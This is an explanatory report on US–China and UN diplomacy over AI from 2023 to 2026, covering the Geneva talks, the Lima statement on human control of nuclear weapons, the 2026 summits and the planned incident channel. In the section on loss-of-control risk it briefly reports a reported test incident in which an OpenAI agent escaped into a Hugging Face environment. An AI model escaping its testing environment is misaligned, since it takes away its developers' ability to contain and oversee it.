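# AI diplomacy between the United States and China and at the United Nations

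## What AI diplomacy is and where it takes place

AI diplomacy is the part of foreign policy in which governments discuss the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence (AI) and try to agree on how to respond. Since 2023 it has taken place mainly in direct talks between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, and at the United Nations (UN), where all 193 member states can take part. By early December 2026 the two countries had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI and to open a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. The UN had a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly meeting on AI governance. Neither the bilateral talks nor the UN had produced a legally binding agreement on advanced AI. The existing commitments are political, so a government that broke them would lose credibility but would not violate a treaty.

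Governments also discuss AI elsewhere. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has published an account of a similar dialogue with the United Kingdom. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) lists a series of gatherings within about six weeks, including a G7 summit in France where AI executives joined the leaders. Neither the UK dialogue nor the G7, a group of rich democracies that excludes China, brings the United States and China together.

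### Why governments talk about AI

The simplest reason for AI diplomacy is that some harms from AI cross borders, so a country's own precautions do not fully protect it. Three kinds of risk come up most often.

One is misuse by third parties, people who neither built the model nor answer to the government of the country where it was built. For example, a company in one country might release a model that a criminal group in a second country uses to attack a hospital in a third. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent handled AI in the talks with Chinese officials before the September 2026 summit. That November he complained of "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent concluded that American laboratories must stay ahead. Such attacks are also a reason for the two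 countries to talk, since an attacker who can't get help from one country's models can turn to the other's.

Another is loss of control, where a model does things its developer did not intend and cannot readily stop. Scholars at Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, cite an incident in which an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) reportedly escaped during testing into an environment belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They see this as a reason for Washington and Beijing to keep talking. If the agent had entered a foreign government's network instead, that government would have had to determine, perhaps quickly, whether it was an accident or an attack.

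Military misreading is the danger that one side's forces mistake a machine's error for the other side's decision. In the classic case, which predates modern AI, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles in September 1983, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false. Software that shortens the time between warning and response leaves officers less time to make such a judgement.

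Governments also have a more self-interested reason to talk, which is to learn what the other side is doing. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reported former officials' view that safety talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Bessent described the purpose more gently in a speech, saying that the new dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (quoted in ChinaTechNews.com, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

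Most UN members have a different interest, because they have no leading AI companies to restrain. On its page for the *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the UN promises governance that reflects the priorities of all nations, not only the most technologically advanced. The dialogue's proposed themes include safety, access to computing power, and help for developing countries in building skills. A government can therefore take part in the Geneva talks while saying very little about dangerous models.

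Rivalry between the United States and China limits their AI diplomacy. Their talks mainly concern frontier models, those at or near the highest level of general capability at the time, and the two countries compete hardest over these models. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described an agenda that included both the risks of such models and the tensions of the race to build them. The sharpest of those tensions is over US export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China. The US Commerce Department tightened these controls on 16 November 2026, three days before the two presidents met in Shenzhen. The meeting left the dispute unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

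### How two governments negotiate

In bilateral talks the two governments decide between themselves who attends, what they discuss and what they tell the public afterwards. Usually the presidents agree at a summit that their officials should talk, and the officials then set a date and an agenda. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping did this in San Francisco in November 2023, and the first government talks on AI followed in Geneva on 14 May 2024 (Sun and Zhang, *Keeping the genie bottled*, 2024). Donald Trump and Xi did the same in Beijing in May 2026 (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). That September the two countries' teams discussed AI during a round of trade consultations, and within days the presidents announced a dialogue.

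A meeting's written outcome is either a joint statement, in which both sides have accepted every word, or a pair of readouts. A readout is a government's own public summary of a meeting. It needs nobody else's approval, so it is quick to produce and can differ from the other side's. Much of the wording is formulaic. The Chinese government's website, gov.cn, called the 2024 exchange in Geneva "in-depth, professional and constructive", and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the talks of September 2026 as "candid, in-depth and constructive". An outsider can learn from such adjectives only that the meeting took place and that nobody walked out.

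The two governments' accounts of the same meeting can differ. After the Shenzhen meeting of 19 November 2026, Bessent said that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked both countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it does not mention military decisions. The omission does not show that Bessent was wrong, since Chinese readouts are often general. But of these two accounts, only the American one reports an agreement on military decisions, so the evidence for it is weaker than it would be if both governments had published it.

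Since September 2026, US government documents have used "super intelligence", or "SI", to mean AI. Trump pushed for the change because the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House said that Xi had agreed to the term as well. But while the American summary of the September summit announces a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", the Chinese summary has a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two passages together, and apart from the name they match almost word for word. The American usage can mislead, because AI researchers have long used "superintelligence" more narrowly, for a system far more capable than any human.

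All of these are official talks, which diplomats call Track 1. Unofficial talks, or Track 2, are between academics, former officials and other experts. Track 1.5 mixes the two groups. Because the experts in unofficial talks cannot commit their governments to anything, they can discuss questions that officials would rather avoid, but their work matters only if officials later use it. Xiao and Zhu, in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, suggest that experts could study where military AI might make a crisis less stable, and develop a scheme for classifying weapons by their degree of autonomy, using only open sources.

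### How 193 governments negotiate

At the UN, no single pair of states controls the agenda. A state or group of states circulates a draft resolution in the General Assembly, where every member has one vote. Diplomats negotiate the wording through several revisions, mostly in private. The Assembly can then adopt the text by consensus, which means without a vote, if no state objects strongly enough to force one. States that dislike a passage can let it through and put their reservations on record afterwards. If a state insists on a vote, a majority is normally enough to adopt the text, and everyone can see who voted against it. Sponsors generally prefer consensus, which requires language loose enough for 193 governments to accept.

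A General Assembly resolution on AI is a recommendation. To create legal duties, states would have to negotiate a treaty and each ratify it. A resolution can, however, set up a body with its own task, and the UN has done this for AI. In the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital policy adopted in September 2024, member states promised a scientific panel. According to the UN's page on the *Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, the General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025, and its members first met in person in Madrid in April 2026 and scheduled the launch of their preliminary report for 1 July. The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the yearly meeting of all member states, took place in Geneva that July and drew on the report.

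The UN process took about 21 months to get from promise to first report. Trump and Xi took four months to go from agreeing in Beijing that their governments should talk to announcing a named dialogue in Washington. Direct talks between the two governments are faster to arrange but more fragile. According to the newsletter article *China, US launch AI dialogue*, the two governments held no formal talks on AI risk for two years after the Geneva talks in 2024. A UN body with a mandate keeps meeting even when relations between its largest members worsen.

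China places more weight on the UN than the United States does. China has called the UN the "main channel" for AI governance since the Geneva talks, while Trump said at the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed global regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

### A ladder of outcomes

Officials tend to call any meeting a success, so it helps to look at what the governments actually committed to. The possible outcomes fall into five levels, each requiring more of the governments than the one before.

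| Rung | What the governments do | Nearest US–China example by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of views | Tell each other their concerns and policies | Geneva talks, May 2024 |
| Shared principle | Endorse the same statement of what should or should not happen | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, November 2024 |
| Communication channel | Set up a line and agree when to use it | AI incident channel, agreed in September 2026 |
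| Technical exchange | Share working knowledge, such as methods for testing models | Planned, according to Bessent in November 2026 |
| Verified commitment | Accept a limit and let the other side check it | None |

Geneva ranks lowest because it ended without a joint statement, a common project or any new rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. It still deserves attention because the nuclear principle came six months later. Most of what happens at the UN's Global Dialogue is also an exchange of views, and a General Assembly resolution usually sets out principles shared by many countries.

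The channel is a less certain case. Both governments have announced it, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, observed that nobody had said which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. Until they settle that, the two countries have only agreed to build a channel. Similar caution applies to closer cooperation. Bessent said before Shenzhen that Washington expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, but only one side had voiced that expectation, and it fell well short of engineers comparing test results.

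The highest level of diplomacy is verification, in which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. AI diplomacy has produced nothing comparable to the 1987 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to let inspectors into each other's nuclear missile bases.

Goodwill between presidents can take two countries through the first three stages, but they need institutions to go further. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise follow-up, a leader's endorsement yields "a channel rather than a process". The paper treats distrust and strategic competition as more basic obstacles than bureaucracy, but argues that talks can stall even when both leaders want them to succeed.

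### Timeline, 2023–2026

- **November 2023:** Biden and Xi agree in San Francisco that their governments will hold talks on AI.
- **March 2024:** The UN General Assembly adopts its first resolution devoted to AI.
- **14 May 2024:** American and Chinese officials hold the first government talks on AI, in Geneva.
- **September 2024:** UN member states adopt the Global Digital Compact, which promises a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI.
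- **November 2024:** Biden and Xi affirm that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- **26 August 2025:** The General Assembly establishes the Scientific Panel.
- **May 2026:** Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to start a new government dialogue on AI.
- **July 2026:** UN member states meet in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue, with the Scientific Panel's first report before them.
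- **24 September 2026:** Trump and Xi meet in Washington; their governments then announce the US–China AI Dialogue and the AI incident channel.
- **19 November 2026:** Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen; Bessent reports an agreement on human involvement in military decisions.
- **Mid-December 2026 (planned):** Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami.

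## The first US–China talks and the nuclear weapons statement, 2023–2024

### Woodside, November 2023

On 15 November 2023 Biden and Xi met at Filoli, a country house near San Francisco, and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, recalled in a PBS interview, *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S* (2026), that he had prepared the proposal with his Chinese counterpart. Few details of the agreement are public. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) ran to two sentences. The White House added that the talks should address the risks of advanced AI systems. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2023) called this a "modest deliverable" and noted that the form and substance of the talks remained unclear, and that the Chinese statement was vaguer than the American one.

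After Woodside, the two governments had a public plan for officials to discuss AI risk in general. According to Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*, the Biden administration had also wanted progress on keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, the people, procedures and systems through which a state decides on and orders the use of nuclear weapons. The two governments did not set up formal discussions on that, but Sullivan was to keep talking about it privately with Wang Yi, China's most senior foreign-policy official. Lawfare found the outcome unsurprising, partly because the two countries had rarely discussed military AI with each other.

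### The Geneva round, 14 May 2024

American officials kept expectations low. *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on 'risks'* (Han, 2024) quoted one who promised an exchange of views on technical risks but expected no joint statement. Each side would explain its domestic approach and what it meant by "risk" and "safety".

Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation. It also included officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, which administers export controls. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. China also sent officials from the ministries of science and industry, the economic planning agency, the internet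 regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office, which Wang Yi directs. Neither government listed anyone from its defence ministry or armed forces.

Each government then published its own summary. The American summary is the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), and Geopolitechs' *China's readout of the first Sino-U.S. intergovernmental dialogue on AI* provides an English translation of the Chinese one.

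| | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Each side's approach to AI safety and managing risk | Risks of AI, global governance and "other issues of mutual concern" |
| Principles | AI should be "safe, secure, and trustworthy", with benefits for developing and developed countries | AI should be people-centred and "beneficial, safe, and fair" |
| International rules | Keep building global consensus; no institution named | The UN should play "a leading role" in a widely accepted framework |
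| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China) | American "restrictions and pressure" in the field of AI |
| What comes next | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the presidents agreed in San Francisco |

The two governments' principles are similar enough that either could probably have signed the other's. Their complaints are unrelated. The American summary omitted China's complaint about export controls, and the Chinese summary omitted the American complaint about misuse of AI. The White House did not explain what misuse it meant. It could have meant domestic surveillance, influence campaigns abroad or military applications, each of which would require a different discussion.

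The Americans spoke of consensus without saying where governments should reach it. By naming the UN, China favoured a setting where it could expect support from developing countries and where the United States would be one of 193 members.

### Why there was no second round

For a few months a second round looked likely. Sullivan held 14 hours of meetings during his visit to Beijing from 27 to 29 August 2024. According to the White House's *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference* (2024), he told reporters that the meetings covered "work towards another round of AI safety and risk talks". The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024) lists a second round "at an appropriate time" among the agreed arrangements. It also lists a call between regional military commanders, which Sullivan told reporters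 would definitely take place, but neither side gave a date for the AI talks. When the presidents met in November, both governments praised the dialogue they had held but announced no further session.

Much of the explanation seems to lie in the Geneva meeting itself. According to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), which draws on accounts from four attendees, the large American delegation arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese officials treated the danger of runaway AI as academic. They soon turned to export controls, which they saw as another attempt to hold China back. McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Washington sent technical experts, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about chips. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should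 Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, concludes that the two sides had come expecting different conversations. Singer also writes that Washington rejected the idea of "chips for safety", which meant easing export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments.

These accounts agree, but they are all American and date from the weeks when Washington was debating whether to reopen talks. The contrast between experts and diplomats is also somewhat overstated. A diplomat led China's delegation, but it included the ministries and the regulator that handle AI at home, and the two American leaders were policy officials as well. The published lists name institutions but don't describe the expertise of the people they sent, so McGuire may still be right about who could discuss models in detail. The Chinese readout does confirm that Beijing raised the restrictions. From Beijing's point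 of view, they were relevant to the talks because rules on who may buy advanced chips largely determine who can build advanced AI.

Former officials disagree on whether China's lack of interest in extreme risks was sincere. Sullivan thinks it mostly was. He told The Times that China was less focused than the United States on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, and so found talk of losing control of it "a bit abstract". Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was in Geneva, doubts this. He points out that Chinese engineers follow American research closely and that heads of Chinese laboratories complain openly about their shortage of computing power. He thinks China is behind because it lacks the means to catch up, not because it has a different goal.

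The disagreement affects what to expect from later talks. If the Chinese officials found the risks remote, they should change their minds as models become more capable and safety research in China grows. Singer sees signs of this, citing tests for extreme risks at Shanghai AI Lab whose results resembled those of the American company Anthropic. If the indifference was a bargaining position, officials will hold to it as long as export controls remain, however dangerous the models become. Both explanations could be true of different people in the same delegation.

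Sullivan told The Times that he advised the incoming Trump team to take up the dialogue, but found its attitude to AI "far more laissez-faire" and its members not particularly interested. None of these former officials describes either government cancelling a second round. Most likely, the Geneva talks gave neither government a reason to hurry, and by the time the question came up again, the decision belonged to an administration that did not want the talks. This fits Sullivan's description of Xi and Wang, who he believed were convinced of the need for cooperation but felt much less urgency than the Americans and expected a long process.

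### How the two governments reached the Lima statement

The private conversation about nuclear weapons was more productive. On 16 November 2024, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed a shared principle, "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". These exact words appear in the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) and in the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson's English account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). Sullivan has since called this a joint statement, though strictly it is one sentence that each government published in its own summary. The identical wording shows that officials had agreed on it in advance, and neither government can say that the other invented it.

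Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, wrote that the negotiation took "more than a year", but in the PBS interview a month later he said "nearly a year". The difference is small, since Woodside and Lima were a year and a day apart. The longer figure would fit with American efforts to get something on nuclear weapons at Woodside itself.

It is less clear who negotiated the agreement. The newsletter AI Safety in China attributes it to the Geneva dialogue. *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, a proposal for new talks by Kimmel, a former American diplomat, mentions a 2024 working group on nuclear command and control but gives no details. Most of the negotiating probably took place through the Sullivan–Wang channel, since the two men had taken on the subject after Woodside and neither government listed defence officials in Geneva.

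The sentence was hard to agree on, even though hardly anyone would argue for the opposite. Sullivan gives two reasons for Beijing's hesitation. The first is that Chinese officials routinely distrust American proposals to reduce risk. He told The Times that they see any American initiative to limit a capability "as being a trap". The second is that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies (the UN General Assembly has since voted on the subject), so agreeing to the sentence with Washington would publicly separate China from a close partner.

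McGuire, who previously worked on arms control with Russia, traces the distrust further back. Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and some argue that the Soviet Union weakened itself by making concessions to Washington. McGuire adds that China never experienced a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, after which American and Soviet leaders quickly agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests.

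On the night of the agreement, Sullivan would not explain why China had changed its position. When a reporter pointed out that Beijing had refused to sign a similar commitment at a conference in Seoul earlier that year, he replied, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today," according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024).

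### What the sentence covers

The Lima statement covers only "the decision to use nuclear weapons", which is one moment in a long process. Suppose satellites detect heat from what may be a missile launch. Software assesses whether it is a missile, estimates where it will land, ranks the possible responses and draws up targets for each. A president then has perhaps a few minutes to choose. A government could hand every step before that choice to AI and still comply with the statement, provided that a person gave the final order.

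The omission of early warning is probably the most serious, because a leader can be fully in control and still act on a false warning. A human was in charge throughout the Soviet false alarm of 1983, and Petrov prevented a disaster by doubting the machine. The Lima sentence does not require that anyone have the time, information or training to do the same. Decision support, the software that summarises a situation and recommends a response, raises the same problem, because an officer who approves whatever it recommends exercises human control only formally.

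The agreement between Biden and Xi is narrower than some press accounts suggest. It does not keep AI out of all nuclear command and control, which includes warning systems and communications, although The Times described it that way. According to AI Safety in China, Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, considers a total ban on AI in these systems unrealistic and would prefer the two countries to agree on red lines and on more detailed ways of assessing and controlling the risks.

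The wording leaves other gaps:

- "Human control" has no definition. A leader who switches on a system that will retaliate automatically if the capital is destroyed has arguably made a human decision, only in advance.
- The sentence does not contain the words "artificial intelligence". It belongs to a passage about AI in both summaries, but read alone it would apply equally to simple automation.
- To affirm a "need" is to state a belief. Sullivan's later paraphrase, that both countries would ensure as a matter of policy that AI never makes the decision, is firmer than the text.

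The nuclear weapons statement does not cover conventional weapons, such as armed drones and ordinary missiles. For military AI in general, the presidents called only for the two countries to develop the technology in a prudent and responsible "manner", according to the American version, or to adopt a prudent and responsible "attitude", according to the Chinese version. Neither version rules out a particular weapon or use.

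Like the other commitments in AI diplomacy so far, the statement has no legal force, and there is no way to verify compliance. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a state has, but not whether a person or a program authorises a launch. An inspector would have to examine the software and procedures of nuclear command, which are among the most closely guarded secrets either state has. Sullivan himself stresses that verifying limits on algorithms is much harder than counting warheads.

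The lack of checks does less harm in this agreement than it would in others. A leader has strong reasons to keep a machine from being able to start a nuclear war, whatever the rival does, so neither government gains much by cheating. That helps explain how two governments that distrust each other could agree without inspections. It also means we can learn little from the statement about whether they could agree on a limit that one of them might gain from breaking.

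### How much it was worth

Sceptics can cite the statement's own supporters. On the day of the Geneva talks, Paul Scharre, an expert on military AI at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, noted that the United States had already pledged in 2022 to keep a human in the loop for the use of nuclear weapons. In Keaten (2024), *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*, he called strict human control over nuclear weapons "a low bar to clear". In Lima, Sullivan said he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI. On this view, the two presidents gave up something neither wanted. The statement did not stop any programme, change any system or give any official a new reporting duty.

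McGuire accepts that the statement was sensible but argues that it can't serve as a model for harder agreements. Nuclear use is "likely a class of one", because there is no other military field in which both countries would willingly forgo the advantages of AI. Unlike the Lima statement, a safety agreement that slowed China's development of AI would require a real sacrifice.

The case for the statement rests more on China's agreement to it than on what it forbids. The United States had made its own pledge two years earlier, and according to Scharre the Chinese military had made no equivalent. Nover, in *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, considered the result a big victory for Biden. Sullivan said in Lima that the long-term danger was two nuclear powers with advanced AI that could not agree on "basically anything" in either field. He later called the agreement "a breaking of the seal". In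 January 2026 he wrote that with the Chinese government there is no such thing as low-hanging fruit, but a month later he told PBS that the agreement had been "relatively low hanging fruit".

The sceptics are right that neither side gave up much militarily, if anything. They are less convincing when they play down the political concessions, at least for China, which set aside a habit of refusing American proposals and took a public position that Russia had resisted. The main source for this is Sullivan, who negotiated the deal and so has an interest in making it look difficult. But China's refusal to sign in Seoul is independent evidence that Beijing did not consider such language inconsequential.

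Experts have since treated the statement as something to build on. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) proposed an official dialogue on military uses of AI as the next step. Sun proposed extending the principle to Britain, France and Russia, and bringing it into the UN. Kimmel asked seven former American officials who had negotiated with China to rate twelve possible topics for AI talks. They gave only two a better than even chance of productive discussion, and one was nuclear risk. The sample was small and drawn from Kimmel's own contacts, but the officials were generally pessimistic, and they had already seen an agreement on nuclear risk.

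### The statement under Trump

Biden left office nine weeks after Lima. When a reporter asked whether there were any assurances that Trump would carry out the agreement, Sullivan answered, "No, obviously not." The new administration let the formal talks on AI risk lapse until 2026.

When the talks were revived after Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, the nuclear principle was not the starting point. The Chinese announcement gave no details of what the new dialogue would cover, according to AI Safety in China, and Bessent described its aim as keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. Sun, writing the same week, called human control over nuclear weapons an existing consensus between the two countries, which suggests that at least Chinese experts thought it had survived the change of president.

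By November 2026 the two leaders were again discussing human control of military AI. The agreement Bessent reported from Shenzhen is much broader than the Lima sentence because it is not confined to nuclear weapons. It is weaker as a reaffirmation, though, because it rests on the American account alone, whereas both governments published the same words after Lima.

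## The leaders' summits of 2025–2026 and the new US–China dialogue

AI returned to the US–China agenda through trade negotiations. During 2025 the two governments raised tariffs on each other's goods and restricted exports that the other country needed, with the United States holding back advanced chips and China holding back rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. To manage the dispute, officials held rounds of talks that Beijing calls the economic and trade consultation mechanism. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led for the United States and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who oversees economic policy, led for China. When Trump and Xi decided in 2026 that their governments should discuss AI, Bessent and He were already meeting regularly, and they took on the subject.

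Under Biden, the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation. Shortly before the Beijing summit, Singer noted that Treasury Secretary Bessent had warned of large-scale AI attacks on American banks and urged the financial sector to prepare. That worry may have drawn Bessent to the subject, but his position as chief negotiator with China probably mattered more.

### Busan, October 2025

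Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, for the first time since Trump returned to office. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the meeting described a trade and economic deal under which China would halt the flow of chemicals used to make fentanyl, lift its export controls on rare earths and end its retaliation against American chip makers.

The deal affected the AI industry, which depends on those chips and minerals, but it did not set up any talks on AI risk. In the Chinese summary of the meeting, Xi listed AI, telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious disease among the fields with good prospects for cooperation. The main result of Busan for AI diplomacy was the trade truce, which allowed the two presidents to plan a year of visits.

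### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first trip to China by an American president since 2017. The Chinese foreign ministry then announced that the presidents had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and would set up a dialogue between their governments. *Why AI cooperation between China and the US matters* (Ma, Wang and Chen, 2026) reports that the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, repeated this on 19 May. AI Safety in China reports that Bessent counted upcoming talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three "most important achievements", alongside talks on trade and talks on investment.

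From the start, AI was one of three items in an economic package, with trade and investment. The trade and investment talks later became a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, and the AI talks became the US–China AI Dialogue.

Bessent spoke of "protocols", a stronger commitment than the "dialogue" China described, which requires officials only to talk. A protocol is an agreed procedure, such as what one government does when a model from its country causes damage in the other. The AI incident channel announced in September is the closest the two governments have come to a protocol, but they have not yet published a procedure for using it.

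The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May opened with a broader formula, under which the two countries would build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Xi used versions of this phrase at both of the later summits. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), by analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, interprets his emphasis on the formula as an attempt to extend the trade truce, gain time for China, and head off new tariffs and export controls. If that is right, Beijing had a reason other than AI safety to welcome AI talks, because new restrictions are harder for Washington to justify while the two sides are talking.

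Specialists consulted for DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much the newly announced channels would achieve. In June, Bessent said the "biggest risk" for the United States on AI was China getting ahead, Seth (2026) reported in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. An official with that view could still want a line for reporting accidents, but seems less likely to accept a safety measure that would slow American companies.

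### Preparations in July 2026

Little is public about the July talks between American and Chinese officials, apart from an exchange over distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). Neither government seems to have treated those talks as the start of the new dialogue. On 21 July Reuters reported that the two countries planned to hold AI talks in September, before Xi's visit to Washington. The Washington Examiner described the September talks as the first dialogue on AI under the Trump administration.

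The expected agenda covered the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property, according to Asia Times (2026). It also reported that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for the talks because it feared China was pulling ahead, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July. They also expected the United States to tighten its controls whatever happened.

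Contrary to the first part of this account, the Shanghai conference cannot have been the origin of the talks. Trump and Xi had agreed on the dialogue two months earlier, during a visit in May, when Trump also invited Xi to Washington for 24 September. The conference may still have made American officials more eager. The commentators' other prediction was more accurate, since Washington did tighten its chip rules in November.

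In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the outside experts MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) advised the two governments to hold a modest exchange of technical practices, with nothing to negotiate. They would confine it to risks that both countries face, such as cyberattacks, AI help with building weapons, and unreliable systems. They would exclude export controls, policy on openly released models, and Chinese access to American models. They also wanted each delegation to include both senior officials and technical experts, which they thought had not happened at the 2024 Geneva talks.

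By September, the politics of AI had become more heated. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* recounts that researcher Jacob Coxon had publicly resigned from the American company Anthropic, accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, along with Elon Musk, then called for stricter regulation of frontier AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that such regulation would require cooperation with China.

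Both governments at first rejected the idea because each suspected that a slowdown would benefit the other. Trump called fears of extinction a "sick conspiracy" to help China win the race, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media dismissed Amodei's warnings as "fearmongering" to help the United States win it. This suspicion may partly explain why the September texts include promises to discuss risks but none to restrain anything.

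### New York, 20 September 2026

On Sunday 20 September, four days before the summit, He Lifeng met Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York for the eighth round of trade consultations. AI was a minor part of the Chinese account of the talks. China Daily's short report ended with one sentence saying that the teams had also held dialogues on AI.

A spokesman for China's commerce ministry gave more detail on 24 September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). He said the officials had discussed reciprocal tariff cuts, the new boards for trade and investment, and an extension of the arrangement they had reached in Kuala Lumpur the previous autumn. They had also held their "first dialogue on AI" under the trade consultation mechanism.

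The American side emphasized AI more. According to Berkowitz, Bessent concentrated on creating a channel for AI incidents, which some compared to the Cold War "red telephone". Bessent called the meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). None of these accounts identifies a specific risk the officials discussed or a technical expert who took part.

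### Washington, 23–25 September 2026

Xi's state visit lasted three days, and the two presidents held their main talks at the White House on the morning of 24 September. At the welcoming ceremony before the talks, Xi said that as leading nations in AI, the two countries had "the capability and responsibility" to manage it for good and keep its development under human control, according to Xinhua's *Full text* (2026).

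Xi was more pointed in the talks. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) reports his view that the two countries may compete in AI but can cooperate even more, and should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". The last phrase reads as a criticism of export controls, worded politely for a state visit. Xi also proposed that the two sides continue their dialogue, exchange views on risks and benefits, and jointly prevent misuse of the technology.

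Trump replied that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking and cooperate more, according to a Chinese-language report by Sputnik (2026), a Russian state news agency. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that around the time of the summit, Trump also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The two remarks are compatible if cooperation means exchanging information without restricting what each country's companies build.

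### The founding texts of the US–China AI Dialogue

The White House published its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the results of the state visit late on 25 September, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) the next day. AI is the seventh of the eight items on the Chinese list, between joint drug investigations and the lease of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta.

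| | White House fact sheet | Chinese list of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | The same words, with "AI" for "SI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
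| Incident channel | The two countries agreed to establish it | The two sides agree to establish it |
| Choice of term | The presidents agreed to say "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

The similar wording suggests that officials negotiated a common text and each government then made small changes. The dialogue's stated purpose is to "exchange views", which is the least ambitious kind of outcome. Neither text names the officials or agencies responsible, sets a frequency for meetings or lists any subjects.

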